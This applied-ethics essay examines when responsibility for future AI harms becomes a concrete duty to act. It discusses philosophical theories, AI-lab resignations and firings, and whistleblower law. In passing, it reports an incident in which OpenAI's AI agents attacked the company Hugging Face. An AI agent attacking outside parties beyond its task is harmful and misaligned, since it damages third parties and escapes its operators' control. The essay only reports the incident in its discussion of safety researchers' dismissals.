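# Moral responsibility for the future effects of AI and the practical duty to act on them now

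## Being responsible for an outcome and having a duty to act now

Moral responsibility for the future effects of artificial intelligence is a topic in applied ethics. It concerns what people, companies and governments owe to those whom AI systems will affect later, and when that obligation requires someone to take a specific action. Suppose an engineer at an AI company trains the part of a large model that enables it to write and run computer code. She thinks there is a fair chance that in about five years the model, or something her colleagues build from it, will cause serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital network's computers. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and several hundred other people work on the same model. What she is responsible for and what she must do now are separate questions.

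Most people would say that an employee who helps build an AI model bears some responsibility for how it turns out. But someone can fully accept this and still not know what she should do now. She could run another safety test, write to her manager, refuse her next assignment, resign, call a regulator, or do her ordinary work and reconsider in a year.

"Moral responsibility" and "practical responsibility" are convenient names for the two halves of the case, not an established pair of technical terms. *Practical responsibility*, for example, is a paper in the theory of action that draws on Aristotle's discussion of the voluntary to ask what separates an action from a mere happening. From here on, moral responsibility for an outcome means being answerable for whether a state of affairs comes about, and it doesn't prescribe any particular act. Practical responsibility, or "actionable duty", means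 an identifiable agent's duty to do an identifiable thing by an identifiable time. The engineer plausibly has a moral responsibility for what her model does to hospitals, but whether she has a practical one is an open question.

### Senses of the word "responsible"

People also use "responsible" in ways that fit neither definition. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish three of them with a laboratory example. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she is part of the chain of events, but few would condemn her. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible in the sense most common in philosophy, meaning that others could rightly blame or punish her. She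 also has a role responsibility, whether or not any tube breaks, which includes checking the tubes for cracks and making sure that someone has sealed the room.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adds legal liability, meaning exposure to a legal sanction. It also sets a deliberately low bar for causal responsibility. An actor need only be *a* cause of the result, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for it. The engineer and many of her colleagues will very likely meet that test for any harm the model does by running code, so causal responsibility gives her little guidance.

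Role responsibility is closer to what she needs. Porter and colleagues include in it the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position, and they propose four criteria for assigning such a responsibility properly. The assignment should be clear. It should suit the context, with effort in proportion to the need. The person should be able to achieve it with the abilities and support she has, which rules out expecting a driver to take over an autonomous car instantaneously. And it should not conflict with her other duties, as it would if a manager ordered an engineer to meet a deadline by which she could not make the product acceptably safe. "See to it that this model harms nobody in the next five years" is neither clear nor achievable as an assignment to one employee, though she may still be responsible for that outcome.

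Responsibility can also be divided into backward-looking responsibility, which is being open to blame or praise for something that has happened, and forward-looking responsibility, which is an obligation concerning something that has not happened yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls the two kinds retrospective and prospective, reports that most philosophical discussion has been about the retrospective kind and about what makes someone a responsible agent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that in everyday speech the phrase often signals an obligation, as when someone says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, but it sets that use aside to discuss accountability. The everyday use is the relevant one for the engineer.

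The two kinds of responsibility are connected. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that anyone with a role responsibility becomes a candidate for blame if she neglects it. But we have to know what the responsibility required before we can judge that she neglected it, so an engineer cannot use a theory of blame to work out what her responsibility requires.

### Goodin on duties and responsibilities

Many ordinary responsibilities attach to results. Parents must see to it that their children actually eat, and a captain must get the ship to port; in neither case is it enough to have tried, as Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes. The political philosopher Robert Goodin built a distinction on this feature. "Duties dictate actions," writes Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), whereas responsibilities dictate results. He gives both the same general form:

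> A ought to see to it that X.

A duty requires a person to do, or refrain from doing, a specific action. A responsibility requires a person to see to it that some outcome comes about, without specifying what they must do. The outcome can be a state of that person, such as having well-developed talents, or the conduct of other people, as when a commander must see to it that the troops attack. Often it can be described without mentioning anyone. If someone is responsible for a dog getting its food, that outcome comes about whether they fill the bowl, someone else fills it, or the dog raids a neighbour's garbage can.

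On Goodin's account, "seeing to it" that X happens still requires A, at a minimum, to satisfy herself that some process is under way that will bring X about, to check from time to time that it is working as expected, and to change or replace it when it no longer looks likely to succeed. Someone who never checked on the dog has been irresponsible even if it ate well from the garbage. Likewise, the engineer need not write the memo or run the test on Monday, but she does need some idea of who is examining the model's ability to misuse code, some way of noticing if that work stops, and a readiness to act if it does. Goodin classes even this checking as a responsibility rather than a duty, because the engineer can choose among many ways of doing it.

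His examples make the argument seem a little stronger than it is. The dog owner, the parent and the commander each hold a recognised position, can see how things are going, and find out within days whether they have failed. The engineer shares her position with hundreds of people and may wait five years to find out. It is not obvious that each of them must check for herself, although it would be worse if each assumed that someone else had checked.

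A responsibility can become a duty to do a particular thing. If doing φ is the only way for A to bring X about, or the only way under her control, then being responsible for X seems to require her to do φ. Suppose only one engineer has the access to run a test that would expose a dangerous fault, and no other safeguard would catch it. Then she must run the test. Goodin stresses that such a duty is contingent. If a colleague builds a monitor that catches the fault automatically, her duty to run the test disappears, and there was nothing wrong with her hoping for such a monitor or helping to build it. Looking for an alternative would seem like evasion if the duty did not derive from a result, as with the duty to keep a promise.

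People can also fulfil responsibilities to different degrees. A person either performs a required act or doesn't, but she can come more or less close to the result she is responsible for. Goodin distinguishes fixed targets, which a person can hit, from receding targets, which are ideals she can only approach. "This model passes the agreed security tests before release" is a fixed target. "AI does no harm" is a receding one, so a person can fulfil her responsibility for it to some extent but never completely. This explains how a company can be permanently responsible for the effects of AI without ever breaching an identifiable duty. It also gives a lazy company an excuse, since any small effort fulfils the responsibility to some extent.

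### Kant's perfect and imperfect duties

Immanuel Kant's older distinction between perfect and imperfect duties also separates having a duty from having to act on it now. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a perfect duty as one that allows no exception to suit one's inclinations, such as the duty not to make a promise one intends to break. Helping others and developing one's talents are imperfect duties. Kant explained more fully in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that an imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a maxim, or general policy, but leaves her latitude in how and how far to act on it. She can choose, for example, which causes to give to and which instruments to learn.

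Kant held that the latitude in an imperfect duty lets one maxim of duty limit another, as love of one's parents may limit what one does for one's neighbours in general, but does not permit exceptions at will. So if preventing harm from the model is an imperfect duty, the engineer may spend Monday on some other serious obligation, but she may not skip the security review every week because she finds it dull.

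Goodin and Kant both explain how someone can have a responsibility that doesn't require any particular act. Goodin specifies the result a person is responsible for, while Kant starts from the end she has made her own. If an engineer does nothing in particular on Monday, the question for Goodin is whether a working safeguard exists and whether she has checked. For Kant, it is whether she has really adopted the end, and years without acting on it would be strong evidence that she has not.

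Neither sets a time for acting, and Kant's standard cases make this easy to overlook, because a person who does not help the poor this year will have plenty of chances next year. But an engineer who could influence how a model learns to use code may lose the chance once the training run ends.

### Why this is not the "responsibility gap"

Much of the writing on responsibility and AI is about a different problem, which *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) popularized. On the account Matthias uses, it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and could choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is therefore responsible while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. This division doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning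 after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The elevator had changed its own program to suit the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular failure. The responsibility gap is the lack of anyone who can justly be blamed when nobody had enough control.

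After the executive has missed his meeting, Matthias asks whether anyone is responsible. The engineer asks beforehand whether to act, and the two questions can have opposite answers on the same facts. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is the main point for a forward-looking inquiry. He also sets statistics aside because knowing how 97% of elevators perform does not show who should answer for one elevator's error. That is true, but a manufacturer needs the failure rate to decide whether to fit an emergency override.

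Lauwaert and Oimann go further, holding that the gap does not affect role responsibility. They argue that developers of autonomous systems must think even more carefully than other designers about undesirable effects, because the systems' decisions are hard to predict. If they are right, the unpredictability that excuses a developer from blame for a particular accident also adds to her duties beforehand. But this can only hold for general kinds of failure, because careful thought cannot reveal an outcome that is unpredictable in principle.

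Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias had identified one gap among several. Their four are these:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | An avoidable road crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
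| Public accountability | Public agencies' explanation of their conduct to citizens | A government that relies on private AI systems which outsiders can hardly scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

Active responsibility comes closest to the engineer's problem and concerns the future, while culpability and both forms of accountability concern the past. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways of falling short of it. Some people don't see the obligation, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that limiting her product's damage to privacy is not her job. Others see it but lack the ability or the will to meet it, like soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully but have too little training or give in to pressure from superiors.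 Following Pesch, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that engineers often have no settled idea of their role and may be unsure whether they are scientists, technicians or business people.

Still, the engineer in the opening case has neither failing. She is competent, knows she has some obligation, and would like to meet it. But she does not know which act would meet it, or by when she must do it. Training and better motivation would not give her that answer.

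Later writers have disputed whether AI creates a distinct responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and splits it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the gap to collective agency or to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute a little. On this view, having several hundred colleagues complicates the engineer's position more than anything special about the machine does.

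### The inference and what it needs

People who argue about AI often move from one half of the engineer's case to the other in a single step:

> A is responsible for X. Therefore A must do Y now.

The argument is not valid as it stands, because its premise is about an outcome and its conclusion is about an act and a time. At least five further things must be true for the conclusion to follow.

1. Ability at bearable cost: A can do Y, and Y does not cost A more than morality can demand of her. The first half is the principle that "ought implies can", that no one is obliged to do what they are unable to do.
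2. Foresight: A knows, or should know, enough about the danger to see that Y bears on it.
3. Difference: doing Y improves the prospects for X, compared with what would happen if A did not do it.
4. Assignment: Y falls to A, and not to somebody else or only to a group.
5. Timing: Y is due now, so that A may not leave it until later.

Suppose Y is writing to the company's board about the model's security. The engineer can write the letter, though she may lose a promotion or her job over it. She suspects a danger five years off but cannot describe it in much detail, and she will know more next year. The board may ignore her, or may already have had the same letter from someone else. The company also has a security team whose job this is. Each of these is a possible reason not to write now, and she can raise any of them without denying that she is responsible for how the model turns out.

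Some philosophers would drop the difference condition, at least for duties to refrain, because they think it wrong to take part in a harmful project even when refusing changes nothing. Even when all five conditions hold, the conclusion may be weaker than the slogan. If writing to the board, running the test and briefing the security team would each be enough, the engineer must do one of them but may choose which. Her responsibility requires a particular act only when no other would be enough, as in Goodin's case of the only available way.

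In the theory of blame, a person who could not have known, or could not have acted otherwise, usually has an excuse. Failing to meet one of these conditions need not excuse someone from an obligation about the future. Van de Poel and Sand note that philosophers commonly assume we cannot be responsible for what lies beyond our control, but they leave room for the required kind of control to differ between blameworthiness, accountability and forward-looking responsibility. If the engineer did not know about a fault when it shut down a hospital's computers, she cannot change that afterwards, but if she does not know about it on Monday, she may be able to find out by Friday. Similarly, someone who cannot act alone may be able to organise others, and someone for whom it is too early to act may be able to prepare. Goodin's account suggests the same view, since a person who must replace a failing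 safeguard has to do more than report that it has failed.

If every failed condition produces a new duty, nobody is ever released, and "I could not have done it" is never a complete answer. One way to limit this problem is to apply the same five conditions to the replacement duty. A duty to find out, for example, binds the engineer only if finding out is possible, requires a bearable sacrifice, has some chance of changing what happens, falls to her, and is due now. If no replacement duty meets all five conditions, her practical duty is over, even if she remains morally responsible. Each condition therefore needs its own check of whether its failure releases her or gives her something else to do now, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a lack of knowledge as for a ruinous sacrifice.

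## What a person can do and how much can be asked

An engineer who fears that her model will one day shut down a hospital's computers can write to her company's board, but she can't order several hundred colleagues to stop work. Most moral philosophers think this limits what she must do, because they accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". But "can" is vague enough that an employee or a company could use the principle to excuse almost any failure to act.

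### What counts as being able

A general skill is different from an opportunity to use it. An engineer who knows how to test a model for security faults also needs a working account, computing time and a copy of the model to run the test on Tuesday. If her manager has withdrawn her access, she still has the skill but can't run the test that day. A new colleague with full access but no training can't run it either. A duty to run the test on Tuesday requires a person to have both the skill and the opportunity that day. A duty to run it by March requires only that the person can get whatever is missing in time.

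Abilities also come in degrees. A surgeon who succeeds nine times in ten can perform the operation, but someone who once guessed the combination of a safe can't, in any useful sense, open safes. Much of what an employee of an AI company might attempt falls between these two cases. If the engineer has a one-in-twenty chance of persuading the board, it would be odd to say she must persuade it, but she could still have a duty to try.

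In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand limit responsibility to what a person can ensure in normal circumstances. The director of a public transport company can be responsible for passengers' safety because she can hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. She doesn't need to be able to prevent an accident in a freak storm. On their account, others can hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knows at least one workable process that leads to it and can supervise that process, as Goodin requires, well enough that it normally succeeds.

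If nobody yet knows a process that reliably keeps a much more capable model under control, then no company meets this standard for making its next model safe, and it seems that nobody can hold a company to doing so. But every company knows it can prevent its next model from doing harm by not training it. Inability excuses people from producing results much more often than it excuses them from refraining from acting.

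When an engineer says she couldn't refuse an assignment, she usually means that refusing would have required too great a sacrifice, or that she couldn't bring herself to do it. The sacrifice may well excuse her. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that a mere failure of will is a weaker excuse. For example, a man who can't bring himself to stop dumping his garbage by the roadside is still required to stop.

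### Objections to the principle

Some philosophers reject "ought implies can" because people can make themselves unable to do what they ought to do. In *"Ought" Conversationally Implies "Can"* (1984), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a man who promises at noon to meet a friend at six. At five he goes to a film, knowing he won't get back in time. By half past five he can't keep his promise, yet it sounds right to say that he ought to. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, because there is usually no point in telling people to do the impossible. Chituc, Henne and colleagues tested people's reactions to stories of this kind in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016). Participants were readier to say that the person still ought to keep the promise when the inability was the person's own fault.

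Defenders of the principle reply that the man broke his duty at five o'clock, when he could still have kept it. After that he deserves blame and owes his friend a phone call, but he no longer has a duty to be somewhere he can't reach. The same dispute arises if a company dissolves its security team in the spring and announces in the autumn that it can't test its new model. Sinnott-Armstrong could say that the company still ought to test the model, and his opponents could say that it acted wrongly in the spring. The dispute makes little difference to what the company must do next, which is to hire testers or delay the release.

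Duties can also conflict. Suppose an engineer has promised her employer confidentiality but owes the public a warning that she can't give without breaking the promise. If she ought to do each, and two separate duties imply a duty to do both, then she ought to do something impossible. Someone who believes in real moral dilemmas must therefore deny either that duties combine in this way or that "ought" implies "can". The more common answer is that only one of the two is her duty all things considered. The other can still limit how she acts, for instance by requiring her to reveal no more than is necessary for the warning.

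Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the related idea that people are blameworthy only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, a man does something bad for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems blameworthy. Van de Poel and Sand follow Fischer and Ravizza in concluding that blame requires only "guidance control", meaning that the act comes from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. Frankfurt's case threatens "ought implies can" only if we also assume that blame always requires a breached obligation, since the man would then have had an obligation he could not meet. This is a serious problem for theories of blame, but it matters little to the engineer deciding what to do, because she is choosing among options she really has.

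### When a lack of ability is a reason to act

Some ethicists have adapted an argument about AI from the debate over how to share responsibility for climate change. It starts from the premise that whoever gives someone a responsibility must also give them the influence needed to meet it. For example, it would be unfair and irrational for an association's annual meeting to make the board responsible for the finances but forbid it to make financial decisions. A company makes the same mistake if it names an engineer responsible for a model's safety but gives her no power to delay its release.

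The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* describes a blunter refusal to give employees a say. When staff at OpenAI raised concerns about its contracts with the Pentagon, chief executive Sam Altman told them that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that." An employer may be entitled to keep such decisions to itself, but it can't then tell employees that they share responsibility for how the military uses the models. They are responsible only for their own contribution, which they can withdraw.

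The argument's proponents add that ability can change. If there are independent moral reasons for someone to carry more responsibility, her present inability doesn't settle whether she should. She may have to increase her ability, and others may have to help her. The proponents have in mind groups who have little say over AI and are vulnerable to its effects. These people may need to learn about the technology, and governments and companies may need to teach them and give them more say.

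The words "independent moral reasons" are essential, because otherwise everyone who lacked power would have a duty to seek it, and an ambitious executive could describe any increase in his power as preparation for responsibility. The engineer's independent reason is that she is helping to build the thing that may cause the harm. That could plausibly oblige her to find out who decides on releases and to ask for access to the security tests, but hardly to become chief executive.

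The same ethicists also consider the reverse principle, "can implies ought". They acknowledge that it is false as a general rule, since the engineer can write code that attacks hospitals but shouldn't. They defend it only where people already agree on what should happen and the remaining question is who should do it. They think guiding AI in a beneficial direction is such a case, so anyone able to help should help as much as she can.

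People who agree on the aim may still disagree about how to act. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that some researchers at the two companies believe humanity will always be able to outsmart and control its models, while others want to halt all new training. Both groups presumably want AI to go well. An engineer cannot use "can implies ought" to decide whether to keep building or stop, because she can do either.

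Its defenders add two limits. The task's importance has to be weighed against the burden on the individual, and the most able should not end up with an unreasonable share of the influence. The second limit also applies to AI companies. "We are the most careful developer, so we must be the one to build it" is an argument from can to ought, and acting on it concentrates power in whoever makes it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company of reasoning in much this way. He said it was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible lab, according to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026). With these limits, the reversal supports the fairly modest claim that being able to help is a reason to help, though other reasons can outweigh it.

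People sometimes take on responsibilities that nobody could have assigned to them on the basis of ability. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She controls neither the speed limit nor the traffic lights, and it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for the street, which is the city council's job. But she may take responsibility for it before she has any control, provided she reasonably believes that she can find a workable solution and gain enough control to carry it out. She could put up warning signs, organise her neighbours or run for the council.

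This is compatible with "ought implies can", because the resident's duty today is to gather signatures, which she can do. She is not usually obliged to take on the problem in the first place. Van de Poel and Sand regard most such commitments as supererogatory, meaning admirable but beyond what duty requires, and warn that a new commitment can crowd out older ones. If the resident wins her election, she also becomes responsible for the rest of the council's business.

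They mention three considerations that can turn such a commitment into an obligation: how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire unique capabilities to address it, and how closely she is connected to it. The problem is serious by the engineer's own estimate, and she is connected to it because she trains the relevant part of the model. Her capabilities are probably not unique among several hundred colleagues. The seriousness of the problem and her connection to it still seem enough to oblige her to seek some influence over the model's safety, though they don't oblige her to take on the whole problem alone.

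### How much a duty may cost

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His example is a passer-by who ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even though he will muddy his clothes. Applied repeatedly, however, the principle requires a person to give up nearly everything he has, since someone else always needs help. The demandingness objection is that a morality that requires this much must be mistaken. Singer's defenders answer that a less demanding morality also imposes burdens, which fall on the people who are not helped.

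Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He lets each person give her own interests extra weight. If *B* is the good that an act would do for others, *C* is its cost to her and *M* is the extra weight, then, roughly,

> she may decline the act if *B* ≤ *M* × *C*.

Suppose, artificially, that losing her career is as bad for the engineer as a tenth of a death, and that *M* is 50. She may then keep her job unless resigning would save more than five lives on average. If the model could kill a million people, and her resignation has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that, resigning would save one life on average and she may stay. If the model could kill all eight billion people alive, the same chance would save 8,000 lives on average, and she must resign unless *M* is at least 80,000.

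So a multiplier that protects people from excessive demands in ordinary life gives almost no protection when extinction is at stake. The result also depends on a probability that nobody could estimate to within a factor of a thousand. We could respond by accepting the demand, by ignoring very small chances, or by limiting what one person can be required to sacrifice, whatever the stakes. Each response has problems, but a limit fits best with how people judge heroism. J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958) describes a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. If he hadn't done it, nobody could have said that he had failed in his duty.

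More can be asked of people in some jobs. A firefighter must enter buildings that a neighbour may stay out of, because she accepted the job, has the training and equipment, and other people rely on her to do it. Even she needn't enter a building that is certain to collapse. An AI engineer also accepted her job, and her work helps to create the danger, so more can be asked of her than of a member of the public. But firefighters know the risks when they accept the job, whereas few employment contracts at AI companies include a warning that employees may have to end their own careers. Among those employees, a safety researcher has taken on more of this burden than someone who maintains the payroll system.

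Richard De George set out what such a role requires in a 1981 article about engineers and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. In his view, an engineer may go public if the product threatens serious harm to the public, she has reported the danger to her superiors, and she has then tried every internal channel up to the board. She is *obliged* to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer of the danger and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

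De George's test sensibly sets a higher bar for requiring a sacrifice than for permitting one. It suits a faulty fuel tank better than an AI model, because an engineer could show a crash report to an outsider. Someone who worries about a future system may not have such a document until it is too late. An engineer who can't meet the test need not go public, but she may still have to do something less demanding, such as writing to the board or keeping a record of what she found.

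### What AI workers object to and what they feel able to do

How much can be asked of employees depends on how much power they have. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what the practitioners did about these concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. The researchers concluded that workers need more collective power, and that teaching them to spot ethical problems is not enough.

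Software workers in general may be a poor guide to researchers at the leading AI companies, who are scarcer and much better paid. Recent evidence about these researchers is plentiful but not very systematic. In November 2026 the news site Axios published a report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wright's summary, employees feared that the companies' internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning the race. This number of interviews can establish that a conflict exists, but not what share of the staff is on each side.

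*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, said she and 1,385 others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs, though the percentage is less certain than the count. The signatures give a rough lower bound on support for pacing among those employees. They don't show that the signers feel able to do anything else, since signing is one of the easiest ways to object.

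The non-profit Palisade Research filmed longer interviews with 22 people and had released 12 of them when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on the series. All 12 people work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade says they are not representative, because it recruited through its own contacts and because members of safety teams are over-represented. An anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is closer to the study one would want, because it aims to reach a wider group. It is open to any employee of six AI companies and covers how their employers manage risk and how staff disclose concerns.

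These workers may have more power than Widder's engineers had. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that internal objections, resignations and public criticism have achieved a great deal for modest effort. He says that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies are afraid of losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) supports the claim that companies fear losing staff. Frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and force companies to pay repeatedly to recruit from the same small circle of people. But a company that wants to keep its researchers may give them more money when they ask for more caution. The leverage also belongs mostly to people who are hard to replace.

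### Leaving, staying and speaking out

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about the risks of AI. Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) says the letter followed a series of departures, as well as reports that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to silence potential whistleblowers. The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to allow open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other routes have failed.

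In all four requests, the signatories asked the companies to make it safer or easier for other people to speak, much as the argument from influence would recommend. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement. He believed at the time that this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, although OpenAI later said it would not take back departing employees' vested equity. A morality that required every worried employee to accept such a loss would be very demanding.

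Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes what tends to happen to employees who object. They meet obstacles, some speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. This is close to useless as a way of meeting a responsibility, because no particular person then has to do anything.

Coxon's resignation two years later reached a far larger audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days. She complained that it was vague. Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and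 no leader who should resign, and he produced no emails or screenshots showing that managers had ignored a warning.

Forlini's two complaints differ in strength. The lack of evidence made the warning harder for a regulator to use. But under De George's test, someone without convincing documents has no obligation to go public, so if Coxon had none, he did more than he had to. If he did have them, publishing them might have broken his duties of confidentiality and exposed him to a lawsuit, and the test does not account for those risks.

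Coxon's warning lacked instructions, but a person who warns of a danger need not also say how to deal with it. Still, a former insider who asks for the world's attention is better placed than most to say what should be done, and this gives him some reason to work out an answer afterwards. Coxon seems to have done so. IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reports that by 8 October he had proposed rules for New York City.

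David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after more than three years with a different account of what he could achieve inside. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he said that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. His case is better read as one of low ability than as an "ought" without a "can", because he still had a small chance of changing the company from inside. He judged that he could do more from outside.

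Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, but he stays at the company. Smartmania quotes him as saying he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Their choices are consistent, because Nanda believes he can do useful work in his job, while Ladish believed the most useful work was elsewhere.

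If Nanda may stay only because his work reduces the risk, he also has to check from time to time that it still does. A large salary makes that hard to do honestly. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, tells viewers of the same series to be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her. Someone who stays could make the check more reliable by writing down now what would make them leave and showing it to a friend outside the company.

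The most recent dismissals may have made speaking out riskier for those who remain. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they received different explanations. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had invited to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email, which she says she did by mistake and reported within minutes.

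OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. But as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial can do little to reassure the remaining staff. An employee deciding whether to report a problem has to act on the risk as she sees it. If she reasonably believes that an ordinary conversation with an approved outside investigator could end her career, we can morally ask less of her than before, and her employer is partly responsible for the resulting silence.

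### What the law protects

Whistleblower law makes it safer for employees to speak up, so we can fairly ask more of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger or a violation of the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

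The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the security team is probably covered, but an engineer who trains the model to write code may not be. The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists, the public or a private evaluator such as METR, so an employee who wrote a post like Coxon's would have to rely on other law. California's general whistleblower statute still applies to employees outside the covered group, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

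The European Union's AI Act extends the general EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer in Paris who gives a public warning may therefore have legal protection that her colleague in San Francisco lacks, but only if the warning concerns a breach of the law.

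The American rules could also change. Wiblin says Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of the flagship AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. If the final text removed California's whistleblower clause without replacing it, a safety researcher there would take a larger personal risk in making the same report.

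## How much must be known before a duty binds

An engineer may have legal protection, access to the board and the courage to use both, but be unable to tell the board which hospital's computers her model might help to shut down, who would do it or how likely it is. Even a suspicion this vague may oblige her to take care, though it would hardly justify others in blaming her for the attack.

### Knowing enough for blame and enough for care

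In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware that the button starts the treadmill with Mary on it, that pressing it is wrong or will hurt her, and that an injury could follow. Some philosophers add that he must believe he had an alternative. Philosophers also disagree about whether he must have foreseen a broken arm or only that someone might get hurt.

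If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault, as it might be if he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Some philosophers would blame him for the injury only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. People rarely think they are doing wrong at such moments, so this view excuses many people. Fernando Rudy objects in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that the view relies on too narrow an idea of control.

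The engineer does not need to settle this dispute, because even those who would excuse John can agree that he ought to have read the booklet. Alvarez and Littlejohn note in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that philosophers hardly dispute that innocent ignorance of the facts excuses people. They disagree about whether it also cancels the obligation.

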